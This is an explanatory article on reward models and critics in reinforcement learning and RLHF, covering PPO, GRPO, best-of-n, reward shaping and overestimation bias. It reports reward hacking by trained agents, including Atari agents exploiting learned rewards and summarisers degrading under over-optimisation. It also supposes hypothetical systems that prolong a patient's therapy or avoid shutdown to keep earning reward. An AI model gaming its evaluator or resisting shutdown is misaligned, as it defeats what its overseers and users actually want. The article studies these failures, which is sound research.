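# Learned evaluators as a training signal: reward models, critics and how they fail

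## A learner, an evaluator and the loop between them

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another model, the learner, so that the learner can train on the scores. Training adjusts the learner's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. Chatbot companies rely on this design, and researchers have also applied it to video games and simulated robots. They use it because they don't need to write a formula for good behaviour, which nobody knows how to do for most tasks. However, the learner gets better at whatever the evaluator scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake.

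The design exists because prediction alone doesn't teach a model what people want from it. A language model begins by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Other systems learn to predict the hidden part of an image or the next reading of a sensor. Researchers call this unsupervised learning because the answers come from the data itself and nobody marks the data as good or bad. The model learns in detail what is likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model fresh from this training that is asked for the capital of France. It may continue by asking for the capital of Germany, because that extends the pattern of questions. In an "otherwise unsupervised" learner, only the evaluator's score carries information about what people want.

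Imitating good examples closes part of the gap. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They point out that an imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unexpected synonym, and that it rewards the model for giving probability to every human summary in the data, including the poor ones. People preferred the summaries of a model trained against an evaluator to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone. When two summaries both came from evaluator-trained models, people preferred the one to which the imitation model assigned the higher probability half the time or less.

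### The loop

The learner produces an output, the evaluator gives it a numerical score, and an update to the learner's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated learner then produces new outputs, which the evaluator scores in turn. After enough rounds, these outputs are unlike any in the evaluator's training data, which is how most problems with learned evaluators begin.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this loop into a research programme. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Games provide a score that can serve as this reward, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score. They therefore proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to learn what the agent should achieve, while at the same time using the learned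 reward to train the agent how to achieve it.

Because of this separation, the user need not comment on every action or work out which of a thousand actions led to a good result, and engineers can plug in a stronger agent when one becomes available. But Leike and colleagues state that the programme rests on two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science, where checking that a route visits every point of a network exactly once is quick, while finding such a route can take exponential time. They do not promise success, and they write that whether agents can be kept from exploiting errors in the reward model is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

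### Reward, value and choice

Evaluators do different jobs, which affects how their errors spread. The usual reward model takes a prompt x and a complete answer y and returns one number, the score r(x, y).

A critic predicts reward that has not yet arrived. Reward tells how good this step is; value tells how much reward to expect from here on. In symbols, the value of a situation s at time t is the expected sum

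V(s) = E( r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Work on language models usually sets γ to 1. Given half a summary, a critic estimates the score that the whole will earn, on the assumption that this particular learner will finish it. Value therefore depends on the learner's way of choosing, its policy. The same half-finished summary is worth more in the hands of a policy that ends its summaries well. This is why a critic's training targets come from the learner's own recent outputs and change as the learner does, whereas a reward model normally trains on a fixed set of human judgements.

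Engineers can also use an evaluator only to select among a learner's outputs, without changing the learner's parameters. The learner proposes several answers or plans, the evaluator scores them, and the system acts on the best one or abandons weak lines of reasoning before they are complete. An evaluator's mistake can still lead to a bad choice, but it does not carry over to the next choice unless engineers train the learner on the selected outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes that practice as rejection sampling, and through it the evaluator's scores again affect the learner's parameters.

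### One update to a summariser

In the summarization system that Stiennon and colleagues built, each update involves four models: the policy that writes summaries, a frozen copy of the imitation-trained model that the policy started from, a reward model and a critic. The critic starts with a copy of the reward model's parameters.

One post in their data comes from a twenty-year-old who wants tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The policy writes a summary of the post token by token. The reward model scores the summary only once it is finished, taking both the post and the summary as input. It might output 1.2 (this and the other numbers in the example are invented). The researchers fixed the scale so that human-written summaries average zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts score differences into predicted preferences, 1.2 means a 77% chance that a person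 would prefer this summary to one that scored zero.

A deduction follows. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π is the current policy, π₀ the frozen copy and β a constant that sets the price of moving away. Suppose the policy now gives this summary 7.4 times the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.2 and its reward is 1.0. Averaged over everything the policy might write, the logarithm in this formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from its start. It is zero when the two are identical. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the deduction: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to those that the reward model saw in training.

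The next step is the policy gradient, the rule that turns a score into a change of parameters. For each token, the computer finds the direction in parameter space that would make the token more likely, then multiplies that direction by a number for how well things went. The raw reward works poorly as this number because any summary with a positive score, however mediocre, would be pushed upwards, and only the size of the push would separate good summaries from mediocre ones. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, the critic's prediction, from the reward. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. If a summary scores 1.0 and the critic predicted 0.6 at some token, the advantage there is 0.4 and the token becomes more likely. If the critic had predicted 1.3, the advantage would be −0.3 and the token would become less likely.

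A baseline that depends only on the situation, and not on the action taken, leaves the average update unchanged, because a policy's probabilities must always sum to one. A poor critic in this role makes learning noisier without steering it wrong. That protection disappears in the common variant that replaces the final outcome with the critic's next prediction,

A = r + γ V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the situation after the action. Any error in V(s′) now goes straight into the learner's signal. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a brake: it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set ratio within the current batch.

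A critic for a language model is expensive, since it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it must predict a value at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with it. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group as its own baseline. The advantage of answer i is

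A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group.

If four summaries of the beach post score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about 1.67, −0.33, −1 and −0.33. GRPO gives every token in a summary the same advantage, so it assigns credit less precisely than a good critic would. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward directly into the training objective.

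Adding five points to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, so an evaluator that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm. Errors do harm when they raise one answer's score relative to the others, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify those errors. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers to each mathematics question. If one of the 64 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with about 1 for each successful answer when half of them succeed. The larger advantage helps when the answer is a correct solution to a hard question, but hurts just as much when it is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant that drops the division, but this weakens the signal from those hard questions.

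Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradient, but it still moves the system's behaviour away from the original policy. To measure how far, rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws tends to land near the top, with density n·v^(n−1) at rank v. The KL divergence between these two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound on the true divergence, which is lower when several draws can be identical. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. One of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached a divergence of 250. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 draws to match it, so gradient training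 can optimise against an evaluator much more strongly than best-of-n can in practice.

### Ordinary cases and the cases that training finds

A test on held-out examples shows whether an evaluator is right about ordinary cases. Training also depends on whether it is right about the cases its scores will push the learner towards. An evaluator can be accurate on the first and wrong on the second. Suppose an evaluator ranks outputs perfectly except for a defective kind, which makes up one in a thousand outputs and gets the highest score. A test on typical outputs would put its accuracy at 99.9%, but best-of-n with a thousand draws would pick a defective output 63% of the time.

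The summarising experiments of Stiennon and colleagues show both sides of this contrast. On news articles, which were absent from its training data, their larger reward model agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the correct version in 97.2% of cases. But when they trained policies increasingly hard against an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One weakness that a learner might exploit had already appeared in the ordinary tests. When labellers improved a summary with edits that also made it shorter, the reward model preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

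The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains the reversal as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strong optimisation moves the policy into regions where the evaluator had few training examples and where superficial marks of quality can dominate the score. Leike and colleagues had already argued that a reward model must be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, so that it draws the agent towards good ones and keeps it away from bad ones. They knew of no principled way to guarantee this accuracy.

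### Three kinds of drift

An evaluator that suits its purpose at the start of training can become unsuitable later. This is called drift, and it can happen in three ways.

If the evaluator stays fixed while the learner trains, the learner can find and exploit its errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze fully trained reward models for the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, then trained new agents against them from scratch. The agents' returns rose according to the reward models, but their actual game scores fell sharply. Leike and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, recommend that the user keep giving feedback during training, so that the reward model can be updated as the agent changes and the user can correct loopholes when the agent finds them.

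The evaluator's training data can also change. With new labellers, instructions or sources of feedback, the same output can get a different score, even though nobody meant to change the goal. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and checked their work continuously. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Such checks keep the labels close to what the researchers intended, but they don't show whether the reward model has learned the intended goal from those labels.

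Finally, the learner and evaluator can change together. Shao and colleagues tried a form of GRPO in which they periodically retrained the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% historical data, because the old reward model might no longer suffice for the current policy. This should repair errors that the learner has uncovered. Wang and colleagues suspect that it can also entrench errors, with the policy and evaluator settling on shared blind spots. They offer this as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors), and retraining does not make it inevitable. Shao and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the current policy at each round, which removed a safeguard, because the KL penalty then limited how far the policy moved within a round but not how far it moved over the whole of training.

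## The pole-balancing critic, and what happens when value is paid out as reward

One of the first critics learned to help balance a pole. *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) simulates a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to it. A controller pushes the cart left or right, given the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The controller's only training information is a failure signal, which arrives when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of the track (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*).

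This signal comes late. The push that caused the fall may have come many steps earlier, and the pushes after it may have been good attempts to recover. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. The 1983 system dealt with it using two simple neuron-like units, an actor that chose the pushes and a critic that learned to predict failure. The critic's predictions gave the actor feedback at every step, not only after a fall. In the version that Selfridge describes, the possible values of the four measurements are divided into 162 regions, and the cart and pole are always in exactly one of them. The critic can then be a table of 162 predictions, and the actor a table of 162 tendencies to push left or right.

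If failure gives a reward of −1, every other step gives 0, and the discount γ is 0.9, then a state one step from failure has a value of −1, a state two steps away −0.9, and a state ten steps away about −0.39. The actor therefore does best by delaying failure as long as possible. Jervis and Fallside (1992) ran the controller on a physical pendulum in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, and they describe the balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall.

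### The temporal-difference error

The critic could check each prediction by waiting for the next fall, but it would have to remember every prediction until then. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains the shortcut. If the predictions are correct, the value of a state s must equal, on average, the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state s′ that follows. The amount by which the critic's numbers miss this condition is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is also the one-step form of the advantage:

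δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the critic predicts −0.4 for the pole's present region, roughly the value of a failure ten steps away. The actor pushes left and the pole swings into a region with a prediction of −0.7, about four steps from failure. Nothing has fallen yet, so r is 0 and

δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.7) − (−0.4) = −0.23.

The error of −0.23 trains both the critic and the actor. With a learning rate of 0.5, the critic lowers its prediction for the first region by half that amount, from −0.4 to −0.515. The actor becomes less likely to push left there. If a push had taken the pole from the −0.7 region back to the −0.4 region, the error would have been +0.34 and that push would have become more likely, even though the outside signal was still zero. When the pole falls as the critic predicted, with V(s) at −1, the error is zero and neither unit changes.

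The critic corrects one guess with another. Barto compares this to the blind being led by the slightly less blind, because the target r + γV(s′) contains one piece of real data that the old prediction lacked. He notes that the method converges on correct predictions under fairly general conditions. But his explanation assumes a fixed policy, and the pole-balancing actor changes while the critic is learning. Errors in the critic's estimates can also cause problems. The idea predates the pole-balancer, and the earliest use that Barto and colleagues know of is in Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

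Barto also works through the case in which reward comes only at the end of a sequence, as when a monkey reaches for food, picks it up and eats it. Suppose the food is worth 1, there is no discounting, and all predictions start at zero. On the first success, the error is 1 when the food arrives and zero before that, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for the last state before the food rises to 0.5. On the second success, an error of 0.5 appears one step earlier, when the monkey enters that state, and the error at the food shrinks to 0.5. With repetition, the errors move back towards the start of the sequence and the food stops causing any.

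Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted the activity of dopamine neurons as a TD error because the neurons respond at first to an unexpected reward and, after learning, to the cue that predicts it. They also fire less than usual when the predicted reward doesn't come.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

The actor receives r plus the change in the critic's prediction, γV(s′) − V(s), rather than the prediction itself. A designer might find it simpler to use V(s) as the reward, so that the learner is rewarded whenever it is in a promising state. Many designers add intermediate rewards because a learner rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time before reaching it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a learner steering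 a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal, collecting reward without ever arriving.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and proved that one form is safe. In that form, the learner receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Adding this reward doesn't change the best policy, whatever Φ is. A bicycle rewarded this way would lose whatever it had gained by riding toward the goal when it rode away again.

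The proof of safety rests on a cancellation. If the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1, Φ is bounded, and Φ is zero at any state that ends the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the learner started, so it lowers the return of every policy by the same amount.

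For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and state B is one step from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Φ(B) is 0.9 and Φ(goal) is 0. In B, the learner can either wait or go to the goal. The table shows the total discounted reward under three schemes.

| Behaviour in B | Goal reward only | Goal reward plus Φ at each visit | Goal reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
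| Wait one step, then go | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 9 | −0.9 |

If each step of waiting counts as a new visit and earns 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, far more than going to the goal. With shaping, as this use of extra rewards is called, each step of waiting instead earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, and going to the goal earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Every number in the last column is 0.9 below the corresponding number in the first, so the ranking is the same. Without shaping, any reward per visit above 0.1 makes waiting forever better than going at once, and with γ at 0.99 any reward above 0.01 does.

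Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with its estimates of each action's value raised by Φ. Shaping therefore works like an initial belief about where reward lies, which experience can correct. If the learner instead receives Φ as reward at every visit to a state, experience can't correct it, because Φ is then part of what the learner is trying to maximise.

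### Why rewards learned from people contain value

A designer who writes a reward by hand can keep to the safe form. This is harder with a reward model trained on human comparisons, because people don't say how much of their preference is about the present and how much is about what they expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice could mean that she enjoys vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

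The usual method assumes that a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour tends to prefer the one with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people judge each stretch by its reward plus the value of its final state, and derive what the usual method would learn from such people with unlimited data. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the reward at the shared starting state cancels, leaving only the values of the two states that follow. The method then learns a "reward" that is the value function plus a constant. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the method misinterprets people's choices. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

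Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with value V to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V,

where c is a positive number and k any constant. Neither affects which policy is best. At β = 1 the learned reward is pure value. Their learner maximises its average reward per step and not a discounted sum, so V here counts future reward above or below the best achievable average.

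### How slight the conflation can be

The example environment has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and a learner that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

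Marklund and colleagues illustrate the case where M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The best policy spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each goal state, and earns an average reward of about 1.12 per step. If the value of the common state is set at zero, the terminal goal has a value of about 18.9. The instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 despite its reward of −1, because the reward of 20 is one step away.

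If the learned reward is 15% value, it hardly changes at the terminal goal, from 20 to about 19.8, but rises from −1 to about 1.66 at the instrumental goal. A learner that stays at the instrumental goal collects 1.66 in learned reward per step, compared with 1.26 for one that keeps moving. Training on the learned reward therefore favours staying, and the average true reward falls to −1, the lowest possible.

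In this environment the failure begins at a β of about 0.13, which is arguably not slight. With M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, it begins at about 0.002. The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, the worst outcome follows once M is large enough and ε small enough. In an extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove that M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient. A trace of conflation doesn't ruin every environment, since in both cases above a β below the threshold leaves the best policy unchanged. But the threshold falls as the terminal goal becomes more rewarding and harder to revisit. When the learned reward is pure value and ε = 1/15, the failure occurs once M exceeds about 1.08.

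Yet pure value would work as a critic in the same environment. A learner that always chose the action with the highest expected V in the next state would leave the common state whenever it could, then move from the state valued at 16.8 to the one valued at 18.9, and so follow the best policy. The harm comes from adding up values as if they were rewards, when each value already forecasts total reward. By staying at the instrumental goal, the learner repeatedly receives credit for a reward of 20 that it never collects.

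### Evidence outside the three-state example

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the learner can't often revisit states with high reward but can freely revisit other states that have high value and well below average reward. Their best evidence comes from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key that it needs to complete the level. It can complete the level only once, but it can stay on the ladder for any length of time. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent remained on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate fault, a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

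These cases fit the explanation, but they don't measure β. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, and their theorem covers only the three-state environment. Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist trained on comparisons of transcripts might keep a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder practising one-minute abstentions, because a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop. A system whose users want it to shut down might earn reward for steps towards shutdown, and stay on to keep taking them.

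The summariser of Stiennon and colleagues is less prone to this failure because its policy is scored only at the end, so it can't get repeated reward by prolonging a promising half-written summary. The risk is greater for agents that receive a learned reward at every step of a long task.

One possible fix is to learn a reward for the change in value instead of its level. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others (2024) on the optimal advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. A learned reward that exactly equals the optimal advantage preserves the best policies. But Knox and others found that learners did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated it.

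Another approach is to model human choices more accurately. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives mixed evidence for this, though it studies rewards inferred from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In theory, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But it reports that the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to actual behaviour in experiments with several human biases and environments. Marklund and colleagues allow that future systems may separate ends from means, but suspect that perfect separation is too difficult. In an environment where a β of 0.002 is enough to cause failure, a better model of human choice would have to remove almost all of the conflation of the two.

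## Critics that overrate untried actions

A correct value function is a good guide to action, as it was in the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues. But a critic that is still learning overestimates some actions and underestimates others, so a learner that takes the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one that is overestimated.

Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the critic estimates each one with independent noise from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so a learner that picks the highest expects, on average, about 1.54 from an action worth 0. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.5. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) relates this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the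 prize.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better that noise can't change the ranking. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) therefore expected more bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where usually only a few moves are good.

### How the error reaches earlier states

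Many critics estimate the value of actions as well as states. Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989, the critic moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. The biased maximum is now part of the training target for the state before.

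In a corridor of states with ten actions each, no reward and γ at 0.9, every action's true value is 0, but noise makes the highest estimate in the last state average 1.54. The target one state earlier is therefore about 1.4. If the critic's neural network adds fresh noise of the same size there, the highest estimate in that state averages about 2.9. It averages about 4.2 one state further back and approaches 15.4 in a long corridor.

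Thrun and Schwartz showed how unequal errors in value estimates can reverse the ranking of actions, whereas an equal error everywhere would leave it unchanged. In their analysis, the goal is worth 1 and values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from it, so a learner can reach the goal by moving to higher values. Far from the goal, neighbouring values are nearly equal, and a small overestimate can make the more distant state look better. If errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate among n equally good actions is too high by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. In the worst case, where this bias occurs at every step, they expect learning to fail once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, that limit is about 0.94. On a path of 60 steps, errors above 0.0094 are too large for any γ, even if every value after the first is correct.

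Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, using six ways of approximating the values. With the most successful method, learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, they often saw learned values exceed the correct ones by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Random rewards can produce the same bias even when values are stored in a table, which has no approximation error. Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, where the options were 170 one-dollar bets or walking away for $0. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated the value of every action, the algorithm's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced them to about $9.60, still far above the $0 for leaving.

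### One estimate chooses, another sets the value

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, picked at random. To update A, the algorithm finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. In the ten-action example, the action chosen this way has an average estimate of 1.54 in A and 0 in B, because B's errors did not affect the choice.

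Double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates, A, to pick an action and another, B, to value it, can underestimate. If one action is worth 1, another is worth 0 and each estimate has standard normal noise, A picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the value taken from B averages 0.76. The true maximum is 1, and the ordinary maximum over a single set of estimates averages 1.20. In van Hasselt's second test, a small grid with random rewards, double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its value for the starting state was not much closer to the truth.

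The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games from the screen image, takes its targets from a periodically updated older copy of itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the overestimates began to grow. In their version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy estimates its value. This raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The score in Asterix more than doubled, but the score in Centipede halved. DQN had already played Pong optimally despite some overestimation. The older copy is only partly independent because it was recently the same network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) accordingly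 reports that Double DQN only partly corrects the overestimation.

In robot control, an action is a set of continuous forces and the computer can't list every option to find the maximum. An actor network proposes the action instead, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under some basic assumptions that this gradual climb also produces overestimates, and measured them in two simulated robots. Double DQN's remedy helped little because the actor changes slowly, which leaves the current critic and its older copy too much alike. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate in the target:

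r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ).

If two critics have independent standard normal errors, the smaller error averages −0.56, so a target that uses the lower estimate can be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their errors don't spread. But a good action may go unused, and later work such as *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) tries to correct the underestimation.

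TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds noise to the target action, so that the actor can't exploit a narrow peak in the estimates. The table gives average returns over ten trials and isolates the effect of taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum | Double DQN's remedy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 1,092 |
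| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,117 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,156 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 10,307 |

Taking the minimum multiplied the return in Ant almost fivefold, but in HalfCheetah it brought no benefit.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

When a critic overrates an action, a learner that can still act may discover the error by trying it. The learner gets less reward than the critic predicted, and the critic lowers its estimate. When experiments are expensive or dangerous, engineers may instead train on a fixed dataset. If the critic then overrates an action that isn't in the data, no new experience will correct it. The learner will favour that action, and the inflated value will also raise the critic's estimates for earlier states.

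Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They tested it on Hopper with DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 improves on. One agent learned from a million varied steps recorded by an earlier agent. Another learned alongside the agent collecting the data, using the same algorithm and data as that agent. A third learned from a million steps by a trained expert. All three did much worse than the agents that supplied their data.

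The agent that trained alongside the one collecting its data gives the clearest evidence, because it did worse than the collector in every trial and neither the quality nor the quantity of the data can explain why. The two agents started with different policies, and only the collector's choices produced new data. The agent trained on expert data soon began to take actions that the expert never took. Its critic had no examples of how badly those actions turn out, and its value estimates diverged.

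One remedy is to limit the learner to actions like those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model to propose such actions and let the critic choose among slightly adjusted versions of them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared methods on Atari data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of this remedy outperformed all of them.

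Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic instead. Their training objective pushes down the values of actions that the learner favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. In a table of values, if the learner takes action a with probability π(a) and the data contain it with frequency d(a), one update gives

Q(a) = ordinary target − α( π(a)/d(a) − 1 ),

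where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1 and the learner takes each of two actions half the time, but the first makes up only 5% of the data. The correction lowers the first action's value by 0.9 and raises the second's by about 0.05. Averaged over the learner's choices, the value falls by 0.43. If the learner behaves exactly as the data do, nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, when α is large enough, the learner's average estimated value in each state is no higher than the true value. Estimates for single actions can still be too high, and the proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data.

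Conservative Q-learning was tested on fixed datasets for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that expert performance earns about 100. On expert data for HalfCheetah, a standard actor-critic algorithm scored −1.9, conservative Q-learning scored 104.8, and simple imitation of the data scored 107. Conservative Q-learning had a larger advantage when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert data for Walker2d, it scored 91.1, against 2.7 for the best of the other methods. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its performance on such mixtures fell as the share of random data grew. A good policy differs greatly from mostly random data, so the method penalises it heavily.

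### Estimates that grow without limit

A critic's estimates can diverge even when nobody takes a maximum. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). There is no reward anywhere, so both values should be 0. The critic has a single parameter w, and it values the first state at w and the second at 2w. The first state leads to the second. If the critic trains only on that step, each update changes w in proportion to

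γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w.

With γ above ½, each update moves w further from zero, because changing w to bring the first value closer to its target also moves the target further away. If γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and w starts at 1, w passes 2,000 within a hundred updates.

Three conditions together make this possible, and Sutton and Barto call them the deadly triad. The critic uses function approximation, so changing one value changes others. It bootstraps, meaning it trains on its own predictions. It also learns off-policy, from data that don't match the policy whose values it is estimating. Removing any one condition stops the growth here. A table would store the two values separately, a target made of actual rewards would be 0, and a learner following the real sequence of states would update the second state often enough to pull w back. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),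 the estimates diverge because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective.

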